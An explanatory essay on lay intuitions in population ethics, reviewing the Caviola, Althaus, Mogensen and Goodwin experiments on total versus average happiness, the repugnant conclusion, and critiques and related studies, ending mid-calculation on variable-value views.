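# Lay intuitions about total and average happiness and the repugnant conclusion: the experiments of Geoffrey Goodwin and colleagues

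## The total view, the average view and how the experiments were set up

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the current debate, in which philosophers rely heavily on their own intuitions about imaginary populations. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked ordinary Americans about such populations in nine experiments. They tested whether people give suffering more weight than happiness, whether people care about a population's total or average happiness, and whether people see any value in creating someone new. On average, participants required more happy than unhappy people before they would call a population good on balance, and they judged it good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one. They favoured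 both higher totals and higher averages, but they cared enough about the average to prefer adding suffering people to a world where the existing people suffered even more. This tendency weakened somewhat when they were instructed to reflect.

### Two ways of adding up welfare

Suppose a number stands for how well each person's life goes, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Philosophers call this number the person's welfare, or well-being. For a population of n people with welfare w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the two simplest ways to value the whole are:

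- Total view: value = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- Average view: value = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

*Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of the field, calls the total and average views totalism and averagism. On each view, the better of two populations is the one with the higher total or average, respectively. The two views can disagree only when the populations differ in size, since dividing two totals by the same number doesn't change their order. The contrast is older than Parfit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had pointed out that utilitarians should want population to grow past the point where average happiness is greatest.

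The experiments mostly used a scale from -100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). On this scale, 1,000 people at +100 have a total of 100,000 and an average of 100. A population of 1,000,000 people at +1, whose lives are only just better than neutral, has a total of 1,000,000 and an average of 1. The first population is far better on the average view, but the second is better on the total view because its total happiness is ten times as large.

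However large and happy the first population is, a large enough population at +1 will have a higher total. The total view therefore implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes Parfit's original wording, which starts from at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. If those ten billion are all at +100, the total view ranks any population of more than a trillion people at +1 as better. Most philosophers who consider this result count it against the total view, though some have come to accept it.

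Unlike the average view, the total view also needs a fixed zero. Suppose the true neutral point were +2 on the scale, so that every life was two points worse than its label. The 1,000 very happy people would then have a total of 98,000, and the million would have a total of minus 1,000,000. This would reverse the total view's ranking but leave the average view's unchanged. So an experimenter who wants to know whether people follow the total view has to make sure participants agree on where zero is, which turned out to be hard.

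The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. If 1,000 people are at +100, adding one person at -10, whose life is worse than no life, lowers the average to about 99.9 (99,990 / 1,001). Adding 1,000 people at +10 instead, all with lives worth living, lowers it to 55 (110,000 / 2,000). On the average view, it is therefore better to add the one miserable person than the thousand mildly happy ones.

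When one person with welfare w joins a population of n people, the total changes by w and the average changes by (w − current average) / (n + 1). On the total view, the value of an extra life therefore depends only on that life, a property that Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call additivity. On the average view, it also depends on how well off everyone else is, so adding a good life counts as a loss if the others are better off, and adding a terrible life counts as a gain if the others are even worse off. For example, if an eleventh person at -90 joins ten people at -100, the average rises from -100 to about -99.1, although the only change is that one more person suffers horribly. Participants tended to favour additions of roughly this kind.

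### Neutrality and the procreation asymmetry

Both views conflict with a thought that many people find natural, that morality is about the people who exist and not about adding more of them. Narveson first argued in 1967 that utilitarianism does not commit anyone to making happy people, and in 1973 he wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) named this the intuition of neutrality and called it "our commonest intuition". In the form that the experiments tested, it holds that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome explains that effects on others still count, since a new child may delight her family or strain her neighbours' resources, but the goodness of the child's own life does not.

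Neither formula allows this. As Greaves notes, adding a person is neutral on the total view only if that person's welfare is exactly zero, and on the average view only if it equals the existing average.

Few people are indifferent to creating a life of unrelieved misery. The procreation asymmetry, which Jeff McMahan named in 1981, holds that creating a miserable person is bad, or something to avoid, while creating a happy person is neutral, or at least not something morality calls for. It can be stated in terms of moral reasons or in terms of value. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, states it in terms of reasons: we have a strong reason not to create a life that will foreseeably not be worth living, and no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Caviola and colleagues state it in terms of value, so that an extra unhappy life is bad in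 itself and an extra happy life is neutral in itself. Someone could accept Frick's version and still think that a world with one more happy person in it is better.

### Which world is better, and what to do about it

Philosophers call the ranking of outcomes from better to worse an axiology. What someone ought to do is a separate but related question. For example, Greaves says that if an extra happy life makes the world better, we may have some moral reason to create one, but other reasons can easily override it, and we need not have a duty to have children. She adds that moral theories that limit the pursuit of the best outcome still need an account of which outcomes are better.

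Caviola and colleagues set out to study value judgements of this kind partly because the theories they wanted to compare with ordinary opinion are about the value of outcomes. They also assumed that even people who are far from being utilitarians think a world full of happiness is better than a world full of suffering, so a question about outcomes makes sense to nearly everybody. When people are asked about actions, other considerations affect their answers. In the footbridge case, a standard example in moral psychology, most people refuse to push one man to his death to save five, but presumably they also think it better that one person should die than five. We can therefore infer little about how they rank the outcomes from their answer about the push.

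Some evidence suggests that the choice of question affects the answers. Before the nine experiments, psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman had asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. In preliminary work, Caviola and colleagues found that participants demanded a larger surplus of happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create a population than when asked whether the population was good on balance. A reader commenting on Caviola's forum summary, *The psychology of population ethics*, pointed to one such pilot in the paper's supplement, with 172 participants. To create a world with 10 people who generally suffer, the median participant wanted 1,000 who are generally happy, a ratio of a hundred to one. The ratio was roughly three to one in the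 first of the published studies, which asked about value. The descriptions of the happy and unhappy people also differed, so the wording may explain part of the gap, and Caviola and colleagues mention framing effects as a possible cause.

Some of the published questions are also closer to questions about action than others. In Studies 2a and 2b, participants judged how much better or worse a world would be with one more person in it. In Studies 3c and 3d, they judged which of two civilisations it would be better to have come into existence, and in Studies 3a and 3b, they said which they would *prefer* to come into existence. Caviola and colleagues treat all of these as measures of the same judgement, but concede that they cannot rule out an effect of the wording. This simplification is reasonable within each study, but less reasonable when a result from one study seems to contradict a result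 from another.

### The shared method

Each study was a short online questionnaire for participants in the United States. For eight of the nine, the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, using Positly, a service that screens out duplicate and unreliable accounts. For Study 2b they used Prolific, a similar platform built for research. Participants earned 35 to 45 cents. They read a description of one or two imaginary populations, answered a few questions about them and then gave some details about themselves.

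| Study | What participants judged | Recruited | Analysed | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Share of extremely happy people (or time) that makes a world good on balance | 529 | 474 | Yes |
| 1b | The same share, with happiness and suffering either mild or extreme | 431 | 356 | Yes |
| 1c | The same share, with happiness and suffering equally intense | 283 | 278 | Yes |
| 2a | Adding one person to a million neutral people | 162 | 157 | No |
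| 2b | Adding one person to an empty world or to 10 billion neutral people | 402 | 369 | No |
| 3a | Two populations with equal averages and different totals | 868 | 789 | Yes |
| 3b | Two populations with equal totals and different averages | 866 | 825 | Yes |
| 3c | Better average against better total | 622 | 461 | Yes |
| 3d | A population against the same population plus less extreme lives | 613 | 482 | Yes |
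| All | | 4,776 | 4,191 | |

Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to find a pattern afterwards and present it as a prediction. The researchers preregistered every study except 2a and 2b, which produced the paper's findings on creating a new person. They also set the sample sizes for 2a, 2b, 3c and 3d by rough estimate instead of calculating how many people they would need to detect an effect of a given size.

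The researchers used the numbered scale in every study except 1a, 1c and 3a. It fixes a defect in earlier work. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom found in 2015 that most people prefer one person at happiness level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. The average view favors the one person, but the total view may too, because level 1 was labeled "very sad" and participants may have taken very sad lives to be worse than nothing. The result therefore cannot distinguish between the two views. With a marked neutral point, a researcher can build cases where the two views must give different answers.

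That works only if participants understand the scale as intended. In Study 3c the researchers asked how someone at level 0 would feel, and 159 of the 622 recruits answered incorrectly, including 96 who thought the person would be extremely unhappy. The researchers left all 159 out of the main analysis. In several studies they also told participants to assume that the imaginary civilisations had no overcrowding or shortage of resources, and dropped anyone who would not. In Study 3d they dropped 67 people who refused to accept that no life below zero is worth living.

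An anonymous economist objects to this last practice in a review that Reinstein summarises in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, written for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Excluding these people makes the remaining answers easier to interpret, but it also removes those who reject the researchers' assumptions, perhaps for good reasons. The objection is fair in principle, but Caviola and colleagues reran the analysis with everyone included for the two studies that lost the most participants, 3c and 3d. They found the same pattern, so the exclusions did not produce the main results in those studies.

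In Studies 1a to 1c, participants answered with a percentage. In the other six, they used a 7-point scale on which 4 meant "equally good" or "no preference" and the ends meant a strong judgment one way or the other. The usual test is whether the mean answer differs from 4. Because a mean close to 4 can come from general indifference or from opposing answers that average out, the spread of the answers also matters.

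Cohen's d is the distance between the mean and a comparison value, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual answers scatter. In Study 2a, participants rated a world with one extra happy person at 5.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.99. Compared with the scale's midpoint of 4, this gives d = (5.06 − 4) / 0.99 = 1.07. When the comparison is between two groups, d uses the distance between their means instead. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The measure is a useful check on statistical significance, because even a slight preference will be statistically significant in a large enough sample. Study 3a, for example, found a preference with p < .001 but a d of only 0.23.

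### The sample size and the authors

The abstract gives the number of participants as 5,776, and Caviola's forum summary repeats it, but the first digit is almost certainly a mistake. The recruitment figures in the paper's method sections add up to 4,776, and 4,191 people remained after exclusions. The abstract of the preprint, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021), describes only one study on adding a person and gives 4,374 participants, which is 4,776 minus the 402 people recruited for Study 2b. The discrepancy doesn't affect the statistical tests, since each uses the sample of its own study.

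Two of the four authors were psychologists: Lucius Caviola, then at Harvard, and Geoffrey Goodwin, at the University of Pennsylvania. Andreas Mogensen is a philosopher, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and David Althaus worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing future suffering, which helped to fund the project. According to the paper's credit statement, Caviola conceived the project and wrote the first draft, Caviola and Althaus collected and analysed the data, and all four helped to plan the studies, interpret the results and write the paper. Caviola and colleagues remark that psychologists have rarely studied judgements about the value of outcomes, and the one exception they cite is Goodwin's 2014 work with J. F. Landy on how people value different human lives.

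## Experiments that change the total or the average alone

Economists asked people about populations of different sizes before psychologists did. In the first three questionnaires of *Making people happy or making happy people*, Dean Spears (2017) asked participants to choose between a smaller population with a higher average income and a larger one with a lower average income. Participants valued both size and income, and on average they were more likely to choose an option when Spears enlarged its population. Caviola and colleagues object that income is not happiness, and that it is unclear how happy participants thought people on each income were. A participant who thought that money makes little difference to happiness could choose the larger, poorer population without giving up much average welfare.

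Spears also asked participants to rank six populations, with ties allowed. Each population had "10 billion" or "many more" people, whose lives were bad, good or excellent. When the lives were excellent, 46% of participants ranked the larger population above the smaller one, but only 35% did so when the lives were good. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Only 12% ranked the two sizes as tied at all three levels of quality.

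Strict averagists would all have been in that 12%, since population size doesn't change the average when the lives are equally good. Most participants did not prefer the larger population of good lives, as a strict totalist would. The total view also gives no reason to welcome more excellent lives but not more good ones, so some participants may have counted more lives as an improvement only if those lives were better than merely good.

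Caviola and colleagues see three other limits in this study. First, Spears didn't specify how many people "many more" meant, or how much better an excellent life was than a good one. If a good life is worth half an excellent one, 10 billion excellent lives have a higher total than 15 billion good lives but a lower total than 30 billion, so it is unclear whether a totalist and an averagist would disagree. This ambiguity affects only comparisons between lives of different quality, not the percentages above. Second, a ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one population to another. Third, some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, and this concern could have lowered the 46% and 35% and raised the 69%.

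### Study 3a: the same average with ten times as many people

In Study 3a, Caviola and colleagues kept average happiness fixed and changed only the number of people. Their 789 participants compared pairs of civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. For 402 participants, everyone in both civilisations led a life "filled with bliss and joy", and for the other 387, everyone was unhappy. Each civilisation would last for millions of years at a constant size, on several Earth-like planets. Participants answered on a 7-point scale, where answers above 4 favoured the larger civilisation and answers below 4 favoured the smaller.

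If n people all have welfare w, their average is w, and so is the average of ten times as many people at the same level. Someone who cares only about the average must therefore answer 4 every time. The totals are nw and 10nw, so someone who cares only about the total should answer above 4 when the people are happy and below 4 when they are unhappy. After the main task, participants also compared civilisations of exactly neutral people, where w is zero and someone with either view must answer 4.

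The table gives the mean answers, along with the distance of the happy and unhappy means from the neutral one.

| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy | Happy minus neutral | Unhappy minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 | +0.47 | −1.61 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 | +0.35 | −1.42 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 | +0.23 | −1.16 |

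Across the three comparisons, participants preferred more happy people (a mean of 4.39) and fewer unhappy people (2.64), which a group of strict averagists would not have done. The preference about unhappy people was much stronger.

Strict totalists wouldn't have answered like this either. The larger civilisation has 9,000 more happy people in the smallest comparison and 9 billion more in the largest, yet the preference for it weakened as the numbers grew and then reversed. In the largest comparison, participants on average preferred one billion blissful people to ten billion. The reversal is statistically significant but small (d = 0.14), and the standard deviation is almost 2 points, so many participants must still have favoured the larger civilisation.

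Caviola and colleagues call this pattern "asymmetric scope sensitivity", because the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger with population size while the preference for more happy people faded. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* likens it to a position explored by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and Derek Parfit, on which extra happy lives add less and less value but extra miserable lives are always just as bad. (Parfit eventually rejected the idea that happiness loses value in this way.) The essay concludes that the public cares more about preventing vast miserable populations than about creating vast happy ones, and that this difference may grow when the numbers reach the trillions. But this kind of view explains only why the preference for more happy people faded. It cannot explain a judgment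 that nine billion extra happy people make things worse, if each of them still adds some value.

The neutral ratings suggest that size itself put participants off. Neither the total nor the average view gives any reason to care how many neutral people there are, but participants went from favouring the larger neutral population to favouring the smaller one as the numbers grew. If the neutral ratings are subtracted from the happy ones, the preference is for the larger population at every size, so the reversal disappears. The dislike of larger unhappy populations also stops growing with size, and shrinks a little. This subtraction is rough, because the neutral column combines both groups of participants and because answers already near 2 had little room to fall. Still, it weakens the case for extrapolating to trillions, since the trend may have more to do with big numbers than with suffering.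 Caviola and colleagues made their own adjustment for the neutral ratings, averaged over the three sizes, and found that the preference about unhappy people was still the stronger one, but they did not use it to test the trend.

Participants may have gone on worrying about crowding after the researchers told them not to. The researchers excluded 11 people who rejected the instructions at the start and 38 who later admitted that they hadn't assumed away overpopulation and shortages. Even so, several participants commented that very large civilisations could be overcrowded. People who wanted more neutral people also tended to want more happy people (r = 0.70), as one would expect if a general attitude to population size affected both answers.

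But literal crowding doesn't fit some of the other answers well. When the researchers asked for the ideal size of the happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million according to the paper's results section, or 1 million according to its discussion. Either figure is the population of one large city, though the civilisation had several planets to live on. Even with only two planets, ten billion people would be five billion per planet, fewer than the 7.8 billion who lived on Earth in 2020. Participants may have ignored the planets or pictured one civilisation among many, which the instructions allowed. Crowding also can't explain why they preferred 10,000 neutral people to 1,000, or why the median ideal size for an *unhappy* civilisation was 100 rather than zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people like populations that are neither too small nor too large, and that some want humanity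 to continue even if everyone is unhappy. On either account, Study 3a is good evidence against strict averagism but weak evidence that people think happiness loses its value in large numbers.

### Study 3b: the same total with different averages

In Study 3b, the researchers kept the total fixed and changed the average. They asked 825 new participants to choose between pairs such as these:

- 4,000 people at +60: total 4,000 × 60 = 240,000, average 60
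- 6,000 people at +40: total 6,000 × 40 = 240,000, average 40

Other pairs had the same levels but millions or billions of people. About half of the participants saw unhappy versions, such as 4,000 people at −60 against 6,000 at −40, both totaling −240,000. Since the totals in each pair are equal, someone who cares only about the total must answer 4. An averagist should choose the smaller population when the people are happy and the larger one when they are unhappy.

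Participants strongly preferred the better average. The mean was 2.28 for happy populations and 2.34 for unhappy ones, with the unhappy answers reverse scored so that a low number means a preference for the better average. Both effects are large, with a d of 1.21 for happy populations. For unhappy ones the paper reports a d of 2.34, which looks like the mean repeated by mistake, since the mean and the standard deviation of 1.10 give a d of about 1.5.

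A dislike of large populations cannot explain both results. It would lead people to prefer the 4,000 at +60, but also the 4,000 at −60, and participants chose the 6,000 at −40 instead. Their preferences were about as strong when the populations were 4 billion and 6 billion.

The unhappy versions also help to rule out the possibility that participants added up welfare but set the neutral point above the scale's zero. Suppose someone thinks that a life adds value only above +10. For this person, 4,000 people at +60 are worth 4,000 × 50 = 200,000 and 6,000 people at +40 are worth 6,000 × 30 = 180,000, so the smaller population is better. But 4,000 people at −60 are then worth −280,000 and 6,000 people at −40 are worth −300,000, so this person would again choose the smaller population, which participants did not do.

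Participants may have read the steps near the ends of the scale as larger than those near the middle, which is harder to rule out. If +60 is more than one and a half times as good as +40, and −60 is more than one and a half times as bad as −40, then a totalist would give the same answers as an averagist. Caviola and colleagues described the extremes, the neutral point and the levels next to it in words, but left participants to work out the levels in between from the numbers. They admit that they don't know exactly how participants interpreted the scale.

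### Whether the answers mean anything

After participants in Study 3b made their choices, the researchers checked whether they understood averages and totals. Eighty per cent correctly said which civilisation had the higher average, and more than 85% could state the averages, which were given in the description. Only 47% recognised that the totals were equal. When asked for the total in the first civilisation, 35% of those who read about happy populations and 26% of those who read about unhappy ones got it right. A further 35 to 37% gave the totals as 60 and 40 (or −60 and −40), so they had not multiplied by the number of people.

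These figures became part of a broader criticism in July 2025, when the Unjournal published its two evaluations of the paper. Bruers, Treich and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, rated the paper highly, and that the anonymous economist who objected to the exclusions was moderately favourable. Bruers's doubts are mostly about other studies in the paper. Reinstein quotes the economist asking whether the answers are moral intuitions or "merely random behavior when forced into the utilitarian framework".

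Random answers would average about 4 for happy and unhappy populations alike. Without the reverse scoring, the means in Study 3b are 2.28 for happy populations and 5.66 for unhappy ones, although the population sizes were identical. Individual participants were consistent across the three pairs. The economist adds that participants had no experience of choosing between populations and earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so they may have reported social norms instead of intuitions, but concedes that this would not affect differences between conditions. The gap between 2.28 and 5.66 is such a difference. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), the economist concludes from the data that ordinary people resist purely arithmetic approaches to welfare, which would not follow if the answers were noise.

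A mental shortcut is a more serious possibility than noise. Participants could have compared 60 with 40, picked the better number and ignored the rest, which would produce consistent answers without any view about averages. Caviola and colleagues reran the analysis using only participants who had answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly, at most about 250 of the 825, and found the same pattern. So the preference for the better average does not depend on failing to see that the totals are equal. But the questions came after the choices, so these participants may not have calculated the totals when choosing, and their correct answers don't show that they thought the totals mattered.

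The economist also objects that the scale implies a "hedonic arithmetic" foreign to real life. People adapt, so someone at +100 will probably drift down and someone at −50 will probably drift up, which makes it unclear what a choice between such populations measures. This is a weak objection to the imaginary cases, because the researchers can stipulate how happy the inhabitants are. It is a stronger objection if participants didn't accept what was stipulated, and those who imagined crowding in a world without it may have imagined adaptation too. The reanalysis cannot settle whether they did, because a participant can calculate 240,000 correctly without believing that anyone stays at +60.

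A later British experiment dealt with noise more directly, by modelling each person's choices as scattered around their true preferences. In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) had 115 adults divide resources between two groups in 22 scenarios. The division determined each group's health on a scale from 0 to 100. In 12 scenarios, participants also decided whether one of the groups would exist. Allanson and Robson estimated that 63.3% of participants maximised total welfare and 21.5% average welfare, and that just over half would create new people only if their health would reach some minimum level. In the published version, *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026), the largest share of participants, 39.2%, maximised the total and set no such minimum.

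These participants favoured the total much more than those in Study 3b, where the totals were equal and a pure totalist would have had no preference. The experiments differ in country, task and subject matter, and the British one had no lives below zero. The British participants also saw the total next to the average, so they didn't have to multiply. This may partly explain the difference. If so, some of the preference for averages in Study 3b arose because participants were shown the average but had to work out the total themselves.

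## Experiments that set total against average, and the repugnant conclusion

In Study 3c, Caviola and colleagues made the total and the average conflict. Their 461 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with five larger but less happy ones. For each pair, they rated which it would be better to have come into existence, from 1 ("definitely" the smaller) to 7 ("definitely" the larger). The researchers told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think "long and hard". The table gives the mean answers about happy civilisations, where 100,000@90 means 100,000 people at +90.

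| Compared with 1,000@100 | Total happiness, as a multiple | Intuition | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000@90 | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000@70 | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000@50 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million@50 | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion@50 | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

A strict totalist would answer above 4 in every row, and a strict averagist below 4. Participants accepted a ten-point drop in happiness for a hundred times as many people, but rejected a fifty-point drop. When the larger civilisation had 100,000 people at +70, the mean was above 4 for one prompt and below 4 for the other, and the combined answers did not differ significantly from indifference, although that civilisation had 70 times the total happiness. Participants preferred 1,000 people at +100 even to a billion people at +50.

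That last preference depends on how participants read the scale. Someone who takes 0 to mean extreme unhappiness may take +50 to be roughly neutral, and then even a totalist could prefer the thousand. This is a good reason to exclude the 159 people who misread level 0.

Other participants judged unhappy versions, such as 1,000 people at −100 against 100,000 at −70. They too were close to indifferent when the larger population was at −70, and favoured it for its better average when it was at −50. But when the larger population was a billion people at −50, their answers were about evenly balanced, with a slight lean under reflection towards the thousand at −100. The number of people therefore counted for more when they were suffering than when they were happy.

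Caviola and colleagues suggest that people have a minimum acceptable average, above +50, and that no increase in population can make up for falling below it. The answers about happy populations fit this, but they also fit the view that each extra person adds value, but less than the one before.

### Adding people to a miserable world

In Study 3d, 482 participants compared 1,000 people at +100 or −100 with a civilisation containing those same 1,000 and another 1,000 who were less happy or less unhappy. The two groups lived too far apart ever to meet, which was meant to remove worries about inequality. In the table, answers above 4 favour the larger civilisation. (The paper reverses the scores for unhappy populations.)

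| Level of the added 1,000 | New average | New total | Intuition | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90 | 95 | 190,000 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| +50 | 75 | 150,000 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| +10 | 55 | 110,000 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| −10 | −55 | −110,000 | 5.73 | 5.54 |
| −50 | −75 | −150,000 | 5.39 | 5.02 |
| −90 | −95 | −190,000 | 4.70 | 4.35 |

The most striking result is from the −90 case, where participants leaned towards the larger civilisation even when told to reflect. Its average is slightly better, −95 instead of −100, but its total suffering is nearly twice as great. Nobody is better off in it than they would be in the smaller one, and a thousand more people live close to the worst suffering imaginable.

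A preference for larger populations may have contributed to these results. In Study 3a, participants preferred 10,000 neutral people to 1,000. A similar preference here would raise every number in the table, and would help to explain why participants leaned towards the larger civilisation at both +90 and −90. It cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in Study 3a preferred 1,000 unhappy people to 10,000 who were equally unhappy. Size alone also cannot explain why the results at +10 and −10 are so far apart and on opposite sides of the midpoint.

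Caviola and colleagues describe these answers as akin to the sadistic conclusion, and they are close to it, but Study 3d did not test it. The sadistic conclusion is about choosing between adding bad lives and adding good ones, but these participants compared adding people with adding nobody. Someone could prefer the larger miserable civilisation and still think it far better to add happy people.

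Most participants chose neither end of the scale. The averagist end was chosen by 40% when the added people were at ±10, 30% at ±50 and 17% at ±90. The totalist end was chosen by 7%, 10% and 16%. The researchers treat these as the shares with strict averagist and totalist views, and infer that most people mix the two. But the ends of the scale meant "much better", so the shares partly reflect how large the difference seemed to participants. Adding people at +10 raises the total by only 10% and cuts the average by 45%, so a convinced totalist might well call the addition slightly better and answer 5.

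The researchers then asked in general terms whether it is good or bad to add new people whose lives are less intensely happy, or less intensely unhappy, than the current average. On average, participants rated adding happy people as good (a mean of 4.85) and adding unhappy people as bad (3.31), the opposite of how they had leaned in most of the concrete cases. After giving averagist answers to the cases, 27% of those asked about happy populations and 35% of those asked about unhappy ones gave a totalist answer to the general question. The researchers suggest that people judge a population as a whole when it is described to them, but judge only the new people when the rest of the population isn't described.

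When a person's abstract and concrete answers conflict, it is not obvious which should count as their considered view. Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, studied such conflicts with 600 people, who could endorse principles of population ethics and then judged particular cases. Their later title, *Concrete Over Abstract*, indicates that judgements about cases tended to prevail over principles. If people generally keep their verdicts on cases and give up the principle, the abstract answers in Study 3d are weak evidence that participants would reject their averagist choices.

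### How much reflection changed

The prompt to reflect moved answers towards the total in both Study 3c (p = .007) and Study 3d (p = .005). The effect was small in each study, with a partial eta squared of 0.02, which means that the prompt accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain. In Study 3d, the effect was significant for happy populations (d = 0.30) but not for unhappy populations taken alone (d = 0.21, p = .51). The difference between these two effects was not significant either, so the study does not show that reflection works differently for unhappy populations.

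Reflection seemed to favour the total, since participants' answers moved further above 4 at 100,000@90 and in the +90 case. The prompt warned participants that they might come to disagree with their gut reaction, which could have made them less sure of themselves, but that should have moved their answers towards 4.

Caviola and colleagues also report that women were more averagist than men in Study 3c, but only under the intuition prompt. This finding appears to rest on a scoring error. The reported means for women and men (3.74 and 4.08) combine to about 3.92, which matches the overall mean when the scores for unhappy civilisations are not reversed. The rest of the analysis reverses those scores, which gives an overall mean of about 3.73. The comparison therefore seems to measure a preference for larger civilisations rather than averagism. Study 3d found no difference between women and men.

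The researchers conclude that many people may support a broadly totalist position, especially after careful reflection, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants who reflected still preferred a thousand people at +100 to a billion at +50, and still leaned towards adding a thousand people at −90. Their answers had moved only part of the way towards totalism, though a few minutes with an online questionnaire may not show where longer thought would lead.

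### Why people may look at the average

One explanation is that the average was easier to see than the total. In Study 3c participants could compare 100 with 70 directly, but had to multiply to get the totals. The average also has fixed limits, so +90 is obviously near the top of the scale, while a total of 9,000,000 is hard to judge as high or low. This would explain why reflection increased the weight participants gave to the total, and it fits the British health experiment, which displayed the total and found more totalists. It explains Study 3d less well, since participants had to calculate the average for a civilisation with two groups at different levels.

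Caviola and colleagues also point to proportion dominance, the tendency to care about the share of people helped more than the number. In a 2006 experiment by Daniel Bartels, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, and the preference weakened when they reflected. Proportion dominance may be related to judging populations by their average happiness, since both favour ratios over amounts, but this similarity does not explain why people favour ratios.

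Their remaining suggestion is that people imagine one life instead of many. A life spent half at −100 and half at −90 is better than one spent entirely at −100, so anyone who pictures the larger civilisation this way, leaving out the extra thousand people, will prefer it. This explains the −90 case better than the other explanations do. It also predicts that the effect should disappear when a question describes no population to imagine, as happened with the abstract question. Study 1a provides some indirect support, since participants required about 75% happiness both across a population and within a single life, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

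### From these choices to the repugnant conclusion

None of the nine studies asked participants to compare a population of excellent lives with a vast one of lives barely worth living. In Study 3c, the less happy people were at +50 or above. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the repugnant conclusion directly, but they think people would probably reject it, denying that any number of people at +1 could be better than a smaller population at +100.

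This extrapolates in two directions. Lowering the level from +50 to +1 is fairly safe, because it should only make the larger population less attractive. Raising the number without limit is riskier, because the repugnant conclusion requires only that *some* number be large enough. The preference for the smaller population did weaken as the larger one grew. But going from 100,000 to a million people moved the mean by about 0.2, while going from a million to a billion moved it by only about 0.05, so there is little sign that a larger number would have changed the result. The answers might also have levelled off because participants had little sense of how much larger a billion is than a million.

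Research on how to distribute benefits offers some support, although it does not address how many people should exist. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 people and found widespread support for the intuitions behind partly aggregative theories, which hold that many small benefits cannot always add up to outweigh a large one.

Allanson and Robson's British results point the other way. The largest group of participants maximised the total and set no minimum level for new people. Anyone who really does this must accept the repugnant conclusion, at least for health. But the participants decided about groups of a few million people, and some might have stopped maximising the total if the experiment had shown them that it implies the repugnant conclusion.

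Reinstein reports that The Unjournal used forward citations and AI research tools to search for follow-up studies and found none. The search missed both the British experiment and the work of Schönegger and Grodeck, so it is only weak evidence that nobody has asked lay people about the repugnant conclusion.

### What philosophers do about it

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that even fairly fortunate people live not far above the point where life stops being worth living, so the vast population may be less dismal than it sounds. Michael Huemer argues that people are bad at grasping large numbers, and that the conclusion follows from principles that are harder to give up. Suppose 1,000 people are at +99. Raise them all to +100 and add 99,000 people at +1. The original people gain and the added people have lives worth living, so this seems to be an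 improvement. Now replace this population with 100,000 people at +2. The total rises from 199,000 to 200,000, the average rises from 1.99 to 2, and the inequality disappears. If this is also an improvement, a population of 100,000 at +2 is better than one of 1,000 at +99.

Study 3d is relevant to the step in Huemer's argument where he adds people. Participants rated a population of 1,000 people at +100 higher than one with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at +10, so many of them would probably reject that step. In Huemer's version the original people also gain a little, which might persuade some participants to accept it. Yet when asked the abstract question, participants said that adding such people is good.

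Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng explored variable-value views instead. In the simpler version that Tarsney and Thomas set out, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function f of its size. The function rises by less and less as the population grows and never passes an upper limit. The view can behave like the total view for small populations, and it behaves like the average view for very large ones. If f can never exceed twice its value at 1,000 people, then a population at +1, however large, is worth at most 2 × f(1,000), while 1,000 people at +100 are worth 100 × f(1,000), so the repugnant conclusion does not follow.

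Such a view also fits much of Study 3c. The calculation here is an illustration, not part of Caviola and colleagues' analysis. If 1,000@100 and 100,000@70 are equally good, then:

100 × f(1,000) = 70 × f(100,000), so f(100,000) / f(1,000) = 100/70 ≈ 1.43

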